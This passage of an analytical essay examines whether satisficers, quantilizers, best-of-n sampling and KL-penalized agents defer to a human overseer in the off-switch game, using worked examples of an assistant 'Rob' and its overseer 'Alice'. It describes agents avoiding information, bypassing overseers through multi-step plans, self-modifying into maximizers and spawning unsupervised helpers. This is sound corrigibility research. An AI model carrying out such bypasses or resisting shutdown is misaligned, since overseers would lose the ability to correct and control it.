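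The limit disappears if some result would leave the agent without an acceptable option. Suppose the threshold τ is 10, A is worth 20 or 0 with equal probability, and B is always worth −20. An uninformed agent takes A, which is worth 10 on average. If it learns that A is worth 0, neither option reaches the threshold, and an agent that then picks at random gets −10 on average. Learning first is therefore worth only 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is below the threshold, so this agent has to refuse the information. If it instead took the best available option when none was acceptable, learning would be worth 10 and it could accept.

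Armstrong has described a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. He meant it as an example of an agent that doesn't immediately want to become a maximizer, since maximizing might take it above the upper bound. Armstrong noted that if such an agent can't modify itself before learning something, it might prefer not to learn it, depending on how it breaks ties. If it can modify itself first, the information does no harm, because the agent can make itself ignore it.

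In the hotel problem, an upper bound can rule out asking Alice because her advice is worth too much. Suppose Rob's bounds are 5 and 15, and it has to pick one of the three moves without randomizing. Switching off is worth 0, which is too little, and deferring is worth 18, which is too much, so Rob has to book without asking. If Alice's veto were worth less, so that deferring came to 14, Rob could ask her.

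This Rob also wouldn't want to hear Alice's answer and then make its own choice. Booking would be worth 30 if she said yes and −20 if she said no, and doing nothing would be worth 0 either way. All three values are outside the bounds, so Rob would have no acceptable option after hearing her answer, whereas booking is acceptable before it hears anything.

A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described another way to make a satisficer avoid information, which is to require that it reach its threshold and never let its expected utility fall below it later. The commenter argued that once such an agent has reached the threshold, it will blind itself or turn itself off, because its expected utility can't fall if no new information arrives. Suppose Rob is such an agent, with τ at 5. Booking at once is worth 10, whereas asking carries a 40% risk of a refusal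 that brings his expected utility down to 0. Rob should therefore book the hotel and then avoid finding out whether Alice likes it. An ordinary threshold satisficer lacks the second requirement, so it has no such motive to avoid her.

### Other agents that refuse free information

Neth discusses the off-switch game as part of a wider debate about whether rational agents always value free information. A designer might want an AI agent to pay special attention to worst cases, or to cope when nobody has enough information to assign precise probabilities. Decision theories that serve these purposes can lead an agent to refuse information. Neth argues that if Rob has no incentive to learn what Alice wants, it is no longer guaranteed to defer to her.

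Many of these theories give up the *independence condition*. This condition requires anyone who prefers lottery B to lottery A also to prefer "B if the coin lands heads, otherwise C" to "A if the coin lands heads, otherwise C", whatever C is. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates it will decline free information in some situations. Suppose someone prefers B to A, but prefers the gamble that includes A to the gamble that includes B. Before she chooses between the gambles, she is offered the chance to learn how the coin landed. She can foresee that she would take B if it landed heads, so accepting the offer amounts to choosing the gamble that includes B. She prefers the other gamble, so she declines.

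Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example using the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. The theory values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In Ye's example, the function squares the probability, which makes the agent cautious.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
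|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The first lottery scores about 0.28 and the second about 0.14, so the agent would choose the first. If it learned that state 3 was not the case, the scores would become about 1.11 and 1.22, and it would switch to the second. If state 3 is the case, both lotteries pay nothing. Learning first therefore gives the agent the prospects of the second lottery, which it values in advance at half as much as the first, so it prefers not to learn whether state 3 is the case. An expected-utility maximizer would choose the second lottery with or without the information.

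The doubly bounded satisficer violates independence in the way Wakker describes. With bounds of 5 and 15, it prefers an option worth 10 to an option worth 18. But it prefers a 40% chance of the 18, which is worth 7.2, to a 40% chance of the 10, which is worth 4. Wakker's argument explains why such an agent may prefer ignorance.

A threshold satisficer never reverses its preferences like this. If B reaches the threshold and A doesn't, B has the higher expected utility, and replacing A with B in any gamble raises the gamble's expected utility. But a threshold satisficer can treat two options as equally acceptable and still distinguish between gambles that include them. If τ is 5, sure payoffs of 10 and 8 are both acceptable. A 55% chance of 10 is also acceptable, because it is worth 5.5, but a 55% chance of 8 is not, because it is worth only 4.4.

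Wakker mentions violations that involve indifference but leaves out the details. Ye sketches an argument in which we reduce the value of A slightly, until the person strictly prefers B to A but still prefers the gamble that includes A. This doesn't work on a threshold satisficer, because a payoff reduced from 10 to 9.9 is still just as acceptable as 8. So Wakker's argument doesn't show that a threshold satisficer must refuse information. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the satisficer was content either to learn or not to learn.

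In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) study agents with imprecise probabilities. The difference between being allowed to refuse information and having to refuse it is central to their work. As an example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet pays you 3 if the marble is black and costs you 1 if it is white.

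The probability of black is a half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. If you find out which urn the marble came from, you still don't know what is in that urn, so your probability for black widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. An agent that always chooses the option with the best worst-case expectation would then turn the bet down and get nothing. It can foresee this, so it is willing to give up almost 1 unit to avoid finding out which urn it was.

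Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability distribution the agent takes seriously. They prove that this rule always permits learning, though it may also permit paying to avoid learning. In their view, a rule that merely permits an agent to avoid free evidence is better than one that requires it to. By that standard, the threshold satisficer does fairly well, as long as it will have an acceptable option whatever it learns.

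However, an agent that avoids information may still defer in the original off-switch game. If Alice answers reliably, deferring does at least as well as either alternative for every possible value of U, so a risk-weighted agent, or one that looks at worst-case expectations, will rank it at least as high. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* cites a similar result by Schlee: under a weak condition of this kind, perfect information never has negative value, even outside expected utility theory.

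Neth acknowledges in a footnote that an aversion to information gives Rob a reason to refuse only if Rob hears Alice's answer and then makes its own choice. So this literature applies to agents that consult a human but make the final decision themselves, and much less to agents that hand the decision over.

The threshold satisficer is a problem because it is indifferent between acceptable moves, not because it is averse to information. It still illustrates a dilemma that Neth poses for anyone hoping to prove that AI agents will defer. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not apply to the agents people build, while weak assumptions apply to more agents but prove little. One of Neth's examples is the assumption that an agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can at best approximate it. Satisficing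 is a harder case because the designer has deliberately dropped the assumption that the agent maximizes.

### Breaking the tie in favour of asking

If the threshold leaves the choice to a tie-breaking rule, however, the designer can choose a rule that favours deferring. Rob will then defer at every threshold up to 18, and at higher thresholds if the rule also covers cases where no option is acceptable. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought that a safe satisficer might be possible, given a good enough answer to what it does when it can satisfy its goal in two ways.

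A tie-breaking rule also matters much more for a satisficer than for a maximizer. Another commenter in the same thread observed that a maximizer will rarely face options of exactly equal value, whereas a satisficer will often have several that are good enough. The rule also allows a satisficer to defer when acting would be better. With τ at 5, Rob would still ask Alice if deferring were worth only 5, while a maximizer would book the hotel without asking if deferring were worth less than 10.

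But the rule applies only if deferring reaches the threshold. If booking is acceptable and deferring isn't, Rob books. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that gives deference much higher priority. Its agent has several goals in strict order, and a lower goal only decides between options that are equally good by all the higher ones. Deferring to the human comes first, then preserving access to the off switch, and performing the task comes last, so it only breaks ties. The paper also points out that an agent can respond to human control without producing good results on balance, or the reverse.

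One could say that a satisficer that always breaks ties in favour of asking has an incentive to defer. If an agent reliably picks one option over another, we can describe it as preferring that option. *Decisions over Sequences* notes that when a satisficer chooses from a set rather than a sequence, an observer can't distinguish it from an agent maximizing a preference, wherever its threshold lies. We could therefore attribute to Rob a preference for asking over booking, and say that Rob satisfies this preference by asking.

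This would be a preference for asking itself, though, not for anything Rob expects to gain from it. If Alice decided by tossing the weighted coin from the earlier example, which makes deferring worth only 6, a Rob with τ at 5 and a rule in favour of asking would still wait for her to toss it. Even if it knew for certain that the booking was worth 10, and so had nothing to gain from her answer, it would still wait, provided she said yes at least half the time.

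A designer may well want this. People who worry that an AI agent will underestimate its overseer might prefer one that asks regardless of what it thinks of her judgment. But Theorem 1 appeared to offer deference that follows from the agent's uncertainty about what people want, so that nobody has to build in a preference for it. The satisficer defers because someone gave it a rule, and its threshold gives it no reason to keep that rule. If someone replaced the rule with one that favours acting at once, the results would be just as acceptable to a Rob with τ at 5.

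## The view that the base distribution does the work instead

A threshold satisficer reliably defers only if somebody gives it a rule for doing so. A quantilizer's base distribution γ could serve the same purpose, because it assigns a probability to every action, including asking its overseers. On this view, γ keeps the agent under human control, and what the agent expects to gain from being corrected hardly matters.

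MIRI's post comes close to this view, though it doesn't discuss off switches. It describes the utility function as directing the agent towards good outcomes, and the base distribution γ as directing it towards safer and more predictable strategies. If seizing control of resources is bizarre under γ, a quantilizer is less likely to do it. The same reasoning should apply to disabling an off switch. We can calculate how much protection this gives for a single choice.

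### How often a quantilizer asks

Suppose that people in Rob's position ask Alice first 2% of the time, book without asking 58% of the time and do nothing the other 40%. Rob quantilizes over these three moves with q = 0.1. (Figures without a named source are own calculations.)

Deferring ranks first in the hotel problem, so Rob gives it as much probability as the limit allows. If γ(defer) is below q, that is γ(defer)/q. If γ(defer) is at least q, deferring fills the whole top fraction and Rob always defers. So when deferring ranks first,

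Pr(Rob defers) = min{1, γ(defer)/q}.

With these numbers, Rob defers 0.02/0.1 = 20% of the time and otherwise books without asking. He would always defer if people asked 30% of the time, but if they never asked, he would never defer, however valuable Alice's answer was.

The formula doesn't include the size of the deference margin, Δ, so Rob defers 20% of the time both when Δ is 8 and when Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and Δ is 0.5. But the sign of the margin matters. If asking is burdensome enough to put deferring just below booking, booking fills the top tenth and Rob never asks. If deferring and booking tie and Rob splits the probability in proportion to γ, as in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Rob asks 0.02/0.60 = 3.3% of the time.

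The incentive still puts deferring at the top of the ranking, and γ then limits how much difference that makes, so γ doesn't quite replace the incentive. The limit also lowers Rob's expected utility to 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.6, while a maximizer would get 18. A quantilizer can't distinguish rare actions that are dangerous from rare actions that are unusual but good, and asking may be one of the good ones.

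### How rarely it goes around her

The same limit also restrains Rob from bypassing Alice. Since Rob takes no action with more than 1/q times its base probability, we can add up all the actions that would bypass her:

Pr(Rob bypasses Alice) ≤ γ(bypass)/q.

If people in Rob's position bypass their overseer once in a thousand times, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time. This bound holds whatever Rob believes about the value of being corrected, even if Rob is certain that Alice is wrong or Rob's reward function counts every interruption as a loss. Theorem 1 gives no comparable bound, since a maximizer with either defect would bypass Alice every time.

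This bound is a special case of Taylor's guarantee about expected harm. Let C(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Then

E_Q[C] = Σ_a Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ_a (γ(a)/q)·C(a) = E_γ[C]/q,

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. To get the bound on bypassing, let C be 1 for every action that bypasses Alice and 0 for every other action.

If Rob ranks deferring last instead of first, the other moves fill the top fraction before deferring gets any probability. Rob then defers only with the leftover probability, 1 − (1 − γ(defer))/q, or zero if that is negative.

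| Base probability of deferring | Rob defers if it ranks deferring first | Rob defers if it ranks deferring last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 99% |

(All rows use q = 0.1.)

The view is right in the top and bottom rows of this table. Rob will defer if people almost always do, even if it sees no point in deferring, and it won't if they never do. In the middle row, whether Rob defers depends entirely on the ranking, and the value-of-information argument matters as much as it does for a maximizer.

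A designer who wants the protection in the bottom row also can't make q too small. With γ(bypass) at 0.001, the bound on the probability of bypass is 1% at q = 0.1 and 10% at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 it reaches 100%, so it gives no protection.

### What the guarantee assumes about hidden value

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be harmful. Carey asks what happens without this assumption. Besides the explicit reward that the agent uses to rank its actions, he assumes an *implicit reward*, which the designer cares about but never wrote down. The people demonstrating the task may lose some implicit reward, but on average no more than k. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to mention something important but will still do it when demonstrating the task.

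Carey then looks for the strategy with the best worst-case performance across all implicit rewards that fit these assumptions. Which strategy this is depends on how far the implicit reward can go in either direction.

| Limits on the implicit reward | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its expected explicit reward, minus k/q, minus (1 − q)c/q |
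| Never below −c | Optimizer or imitator, whichever guarantee is higher | Highest explicit reward minus c, or the imitator's expected explicit reward minus k |
| None | Imitator | Its expected explicit reward minus k |

Taylor's original case is the top row with c at zero. If losses are limited but gains aren't, the designer has no reason to compromise and should either optimize and accept the largest possible loss, or copy the demonstrations. If neither is limited, any departure from the demonstrations can do unlimited damage.

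The bottom row is awkward for deference because asking may have hidden benefits. Suppose people ask Alice 20% of the time and book at once 80% of the time. Rob's explicit reward ranks booking higher because asking is slow, so at q = 0.5 Rob always books. But asking brings a hidden gain averaging 40 (Alice sometimes spots a disaster), and booking without asking brings a hidden loss averaging 10. People break even on average, since 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, but Rob never asks, so he loses 10 on average. If both figures were a thousand times larger, people would still break even and Rob would lose 10,000.

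Carey's proof for the unlimited case uses a construction of this kind, with a hidden loss on an action that the agent takes more often than people do and a hidden gain on one that it takes less often. An agent that asks less often than people do can therefore miss a hidden gain from asking. If we know that this gain is at most 40, the top row still gives Rob a guarantee, but its penalty is 0.5 × 40/0.5 = 40, which is larger than Rob's actual loss of 10.

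So Taylor's guarantee is most useful when bypassing the overseer is a harm that people rarely cause. It is less useful when asking the overseer is a benefit that people often provide, because people sometimes don't ask, and the quantilizer may stop asking while still doing only what people do.

### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. You will very likely get a good apple, even though you have no reason to trust any particular one. The paper shows how a designer could set the fraction q by estimating the average error c under the trusted distribution, choosing an acceptable level of risk r, and keeping the top c/r of actions. For bypassing, a base rate of 0.001 and an acceptable risk of 0.01 give q = 0.1.

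But they also ask where trusted distributions come from, and how anyone would estimate c or choose r. A designer can keep adjusting the fraction and see performance appear to improve, while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly without warning. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing agents from exploiting flaws in their rewards, also says that the right quantile and distribution are both hard to set.

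To get deference, the designer needs demonstrations in which people defer to someone, and many datasets won't contain any. The people who controlled Carey's simulated hopping robot had six keys, two for each joint, and no way to consult a supervisor. A quantilizer built on those recordings has γ(defer) = 0, so it never defers at any q. Records of people booking hotels for themselves would also lack deference. Records of personal assistants would be better, although an assistant who has worked for someone for ten years probably asks less often than we'd want a new AI agent to.

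A base rate that is low on average can still be high in the cases that matter. Suppose that Alice objects to a plan in one situation out of every 300, and that people in Rob's position go ahead anyway in 30% of those situations. They bypass her in only 0.3/300 = 0.001 of all situations. But Rob quantilizes within the situation it is in. When Alice objects, γ(bypass) is 0.3, and if Rob ranks bypassing first, it bypasses her every time. The bound of 1% still holds on average, because she objects in only one situation out of 300. To protect her, the base rate has to be low *given that she has objected*, which is a much stronger requirement on the data.

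In practice γ would usually be a learned model of what people do, and the model can be wrong about rare actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related design, in which a penalty keeps a reward-seeking agent close to a Bayesian model of a trusted person. Staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. In an unfamiliar setting, a Bayesian imitator is uncertain what the person would do, so it can't rule out an action just because it has never seen the person take it. Shutdown is an unfamiliar setting for any model of human behavior, since people don't have off switches. If the person would bypass an overseer one time in a thousand but the model puts the rate at one in twenty, the bound at q = 0.1 is 50% instead of 1%.

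A different difficulty is that a model that predicts people almost perfectly puts γ(defer) close to zero when the person would book and close to one when the person would ask. Rob then almost never asks in the first case and almost always asks in the second. These cases are at opposite ends of the table above, where Rob's ranking has little effect, so a designer might as well build an imitator.

Some choices of γ work against deference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays active and keeps its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends this work to other decision rules, including quantilization, in one case with a uniform base distribution. A uniform γ gives no protection, because the bound that was supposed to protect Alice also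 limits how often Rob switches off. If Rob has a thousand options and only one of them is switching off, then γ(switch off) is 0.001, and a 0.1-quantilizer switches off at most 1% of the time, even if its utility function ranks switching off first.

The designer could instead edit γ by hand. If deferring ranks first, raising γ(defer) from 0.02 to q is enough to make Rob always ask, and if asking is harmless, the change doesn't add to the expected harm. If deferring ranks last, the designer would have to raise γ(defer) nearly to 1 to make Rob ask. At that point γ would be a rule in favour of asking rather than a description of what people do. It would be much like a satisficer's tie-breaking rule, except that it would still work when asking scores badly.

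Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizing agent like Rob has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the explicit reward differs from what the designer wants.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Explicit reward | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
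| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Keep going and travel far |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by explicit reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate those. He compared quantilizers using fractions from 0.5 down to 0.01 with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the explicit reward.

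The maximizing agents earned high explicit reward in ways the designer wouldn't want. In Mountain Car the agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, and in Video Pinball it bounced the ball between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did more of what the designer wanted than the maximizing agents in all three environments.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q were barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

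The pattern also doesn't match the theory very well. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the implicit reward can't be positive, but the best of the three results came from Hopper. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while these networks only approximated one from a sample of demonstrations. Sample size may have mattered, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 recordings for Hopper but about four for Video Pinball, which isn't much for a network to learn from.

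These experiments measure *specification gaming*, which is scoring well on the stated reward while failing at what the designer meant. None of the environments contains an overseer, a request for permission or an off switch. The results support the general claim that staying near human behavior prevents some bad behavior, but they don't measure how often a quantilizer would defer.

### Best-of-n sampling

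Quantilizers as Taylor defined them are rare in practice, but developers of language models often use a similar method called *best-of-n sampling*. A model produces n responses to a prompt, a second model (the *reward model*) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The first model's distribution over responses serves as γ.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the fact that best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. The system can return only a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given response in n attempts is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. Best-of-10 therefore obeys the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer. Suppose asking the user ranks first and the model asks 2% of the time. Best-of-10 then asks whenever at least one of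 the ten responses does, which happens 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% of the time. The quantilizer asks 20% of the time.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in best-of-n sampling, in which performance rises and then falls as n grows because the system increasingly selects responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which performance fell once n went above 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about as much disagreement as in real data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a theorem on the existence of such a turning point.

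Sriraman and Block propose a quantilizer as a remedy, though they use another name for it. They look for the distribution that maximizes predicted reward minus a penalty for making responses more than M times as likely as under the original model. The optimal distribution samples from the top 1/M of the original model's responses, in proportion to how likely they were, which is quantilization with q = 1/M. To approximate it with M = 10, the system could draw 100 responses and return one at random from the best ten.

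This lets the system draw more samples without putting more pressure on the reward model. Let ε be the reward model's error rate when it judges which of two typical responses is better. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound on how far the system falls short of a chosen comparison model contains a term of roughly n·ε, so drawing more samples can make the result worse. In the modified version that term is M·ε, however many samples the system draws. The shortfall is in *win rate*, or how often a judge would prefer the system's response to one from the original model. Sriraman and Block don't look at whether the chosen response asks for permission.

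### Penalties for straying from the original model

Developers also train language models with a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution P has moved from γ. It is the average of log(P(a)/γ(a)) over actions drawn from P. Training maximizes expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the agent closer to γ.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the solution: each output's probability is proportional to γ(a)·exp(R(a)/β), where R is the reward. The odds between two outputs therefore depend on how much their rewards differ, and not only on which is higher. For Rob, this brings the deference margin back. As long as booking at once is the next-best move,

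Pr(defer)/Pr(book at once) = (γ(defer)/γ(book at once))·exp(Δ/β).

With the same base distribution as before and β = 2, Rob defers about 65% of the time when Δ is 8. When Δ is 0.5, it defers about 4% of the time, barely above the 3.3% with no margin at all.

| Rule | Defers when Δ = 8 | Defers when Δ = 0.5 | Bypass rate if people bypass once in 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 20% | At most 1% |
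| Best-of-10 | 18% | 18% | At most 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 65% | 4% | No fixed limit |

An agent trained this way has a reason to defer in the sense of Theorem 1, because it defers more often when Alice's answer is worth more. But it lacks the quantilizer's protection against a wrong reward. If bypassing Alice has a base probability of 0.001 and a reward 20 units above any other action's, the KL-penalized Rob bypasses her about 96% of the time.

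A small total divergence doesn't imply a limit on each action. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known result that the divergence of best-of-n from its original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for best-of-10. For a quantilizer whose cut-off falls cleanly between actions, the divergence from γ is log(1/q), or about 2.3 at q = 0.1. The quantilizer diverges more on average, but both methods make any single action at most ten times as likely as it was originally. A designer who cares about rare acts of disobedience should look at that limit rather than the average divergence.

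None of this work on best-of-n sampling and KL penalties appears to measure deference. A language model can respond by asking for approval, so researchers could easily count how often it does this before and after selection. There are also plenty of ways to test what agents do when someone tries to stop them. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, presents a method for turning any agent trajectory into a shutdown evaluation. But nobody seems to have published such a test comparing a quantilizer with a maximizer.

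### Whether the limit is worth its price

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization across the board significantly reduces performance and is unlikely to be worth the loss. This is a judgment about an engineering trade-off rather than an experimental result, but Rob's case shows how the trade-off might turn out. Rob loses more than a third of the value it could have had, most of the time because the limit stops it from asking.

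*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more favourable to limits. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, but the same kind of agent under a tight enough KL constraint can improve on current performance. The theorem shows that a suitable objective exists for any given amount of information about what people want. It doesn't show that every imperfect objective is suitable, and it doesn't involve an overseer.

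DeepMind's paper also describes a more direct approach, in which agents ask the user for approval before consequential actions, such as finalizing an expensive purchase. It suggests that developers might train agents to keep people informed and in control by choosing the right data and rewards, without changing the algorithm. In the terms used here, such training raises γ(defer). If it made the model ask in 30% of such cases, a 0.1-quantilizer built on that model would always ask when deferring ranked first, and the limit on optimization would only have to guard against bypassing.

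According to the same paper, users may prefer agents to work with less checking as the agents become more reliable. If developers then use records of that work as the next base distribution, γ(defer) will fall. If it fell from 30% to 2%, Rob would go from always asking to asking one time in five, even if Alice's answer were worth as much as before.

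## One choice at a time or a whole plan

Nearly all the calculations so far give Rob a single choice. Real assistants make long series of choices, and a rule that limits each choice may not limit the series in the same way. An agent may also get the chance, somewhere along the way, to replace its own rule. Both possibilities matter for deference, because asking Alice is the first step of a plan. Rob passes up something it could have now for something that is better on average later. (Figures without a named source are own calculations.)

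### Sally the Satisficer

BruceyB gave the standard example in a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Sally wants paperclips and accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9. She goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. She knows all this in advance.

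Before the toss, Sally works out what she will do. If she wins, 9 paperclips will satisfy her, so she will take them. She can therefore expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

Sally's problem is that she will take a good enough offer now even though she knows a better one is coming. The example assumes that she takes the first acceptable prize, but a different tie-breaking rule wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If she chose at random between taking the 9 and waiting for the 10, her expected prize before the toss would be 8.75, which is still too low. It reaches 9 only if she is certain to wait.

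Rob can get into the same position. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hotel is full, in which case Rob gets nothing. Otherwise Rob faces the first hotel problem, where booking at once is worth 10 and asking Alice is worth 18. Let the threshold τ be 9. Once Rob has found a free room, booking it meets the threshold, so Rob may book without asking. But before Rob knows whether a room is free, a plan to book at once is worth only 5, and a plan to ask first is worth 9. If Rob applies its threshold to whole plans, it has to ask, because only the plan to ask meets the threshold.

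This doesn't make plan-level satisficers deferential in general. With τ at 4, the plan to book at once is good enough too. The range of thresholds that force Rob to ask now runs from 5 to 9.

Commenters pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she were *updateless*, that is, if she picked the best strategy at the start and followed it. Armstrong took this as support for his view, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. Another commenter replied that it would be more like a satisficer than Armstrong suggested, because its tie-breaking rule still decides between strategies that all exceed the threshold. Rob with τ at 4 is an example.

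Another objection was that Sally changes from one kind of agent into another halfway through. The objector argued that an agent content with an expected 9 would be content before the toss, and that an agent with a bounded utility function wouldn't care about the difference between 9 and 10. The objector is right about bounded utility, because with a cap at 9, Sally's expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. But a Sally who is content with an expected 9 can be content before the toss only if she can rely on herself to refuse the 9 later, and she can't.

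### Turning into a maximizer

Armstrong's post makes a more general argument. Expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer in charge as with a satisficer, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. So a satisficer with a plan that reaches its threshold can also reach it by turning into a maximizer and letting that agent plan. This is easier than carrying out the original plan when that plan is complicated and self-modification is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have programmed very good rules against every variant of this trick.

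For most satisficers, this shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable. Sally is unusual because she has no other acceptable option. One commenter asked why a satisficer wouldn't stay as it is if it already expected to reach its threshold that way. Armstrong replied that an agent that was always content to stay as it is would never get anything done. That doesn't seem to follow, since a satisficer can expect to reach its threshold precisely because it expects to act later. Whether it rewrites itself then depends on its rule for choosing among acceptable options, and a rule that favours the easiest route might well lead it to become a maximizer.

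Another commenter thought the more likely problem was that a satisficer would build a maximizing helper, which might keep operating unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied. That would be worse for Alice than a change in Rob itself, because the helper could still be running after she switched Rob off.

Armstrong allowed one exception to his inequality, for cases where other agents penalize you specifically for being a maximizer. An overseer could do this. If there were even a 1% chance that the game show would catch Sally rewriting herself and send her home with nothing, becoming a maximizer would be worth 8.91 and would no longer meet her threshold.

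Whether the new agent defers also depends on what it maximizes. The off-switch argument gives a paperclip maximizer with a fixed goal no reason to wait for a human's answer, because the answer contains no information about that goal. Rob could become that kind of agent or one that is still unsure what Alice wants. The two successors behave differently in the first hotel problem.

| Rob's successor | Its estimate for booking at once | Its estimate for asking | What it does | Value by Rob's estimate |
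|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays uncertain about Alice's preferences | 10 | 18 | Asks | 18 |
| Treats the booking as worth exactly 10 | 10 | 6 | Books | 10 |

The successor with the fixed estimate expects Alice to block a good booking 40% of the time, so it expects to lose 4 by asking. The uncertain successor regains the whole incentive from Theorem 1, including the last step that satisficing had removed. In this one respect, Alice would be better off if Rob stopped being a satisficer. But Rob has to choose the asking successor only if τ is above 10, the same window as before.

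In a later post, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong conceded that his argument, at least in its direct form, does not apply to some designs. His example is the doubly bounded satisficer, which has to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound.

In the post, the bounds apply to a whole policy, not to each choice. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must pick one. Always taking the higher number is worth 2/3 on average, and picking at random is worth 1/2. If the bounds are close to 2/3 on either side, the agent has to maximize. If they are lower, it might take the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. Armstrong gives the value of this policy as 19/48, which can't be right because it is less than 1/2, and the policy does better than picking at random. The correct value is 25/48. Someone who watched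 this agent make a single choice couldn't tell whether it was staying within its bounds, because the bounds apply to an average over all the numbers it might see.

### Quantilizing steps and quantilizing plans

A designer of a quantilizer also has to decide whether it samples one choice at a time or a whole plan. Suppose that bypassing Alice takes two steps, such as finding the setting that requires her approval and then switching it off. People in Rob's position take the first step one time in a thousand. Of those who take it, one in a thousand also takes the second, so the full bypass happens one time in a million.

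If Rob quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, it can take each step up to ten times as often as people do, or one time in a hundred, so it can complete the bypass up to once in 10,000 times. If Rob instead samples whole plans from the best tenth of human plans, the tenfold limit applies to the whole bypass, so Rob completes it at most once in 100,000 times.

If Rob quantilizes each step, he may carry out a bypass of n steps at up to 1/qⁿ times the human rate. If he quantilizes whole plans, the limit is 1/q times the human rate. The difference is greatest when every step looks ordinary. Suppose a bypass takes ten steps, each of which people take half the time. Quantilizing each step then gives no protection, because Rob may take every step with certainty.

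| How Rob could bypass Alice | How often people do it | Limit if Rob quantilizes each step | Limit if Rob quantilizes whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, each with base probability 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ten steps, each with base probability 0.5 | About 0.1% | 100% | About 1% |
| One step with base probability 0.001, and 100 chances to take it | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |

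(All rows use q = 0.1. In the last row, people decide independently each time.)

The comparison reverses in the last row, where people have a hundred chances to bypass Alice and do so at least once in 9.5% of cases. A quantilizer of whole plans can draw nearly all its plans from those cases. The stepwise quantilizer has to keep its probability of bypassing her below 1% at every chance, which makes its total probability somewhat lower. Neither limit is very reassuring, because a single bypass is enough if Rob uses it to replace itself with a maximizer.

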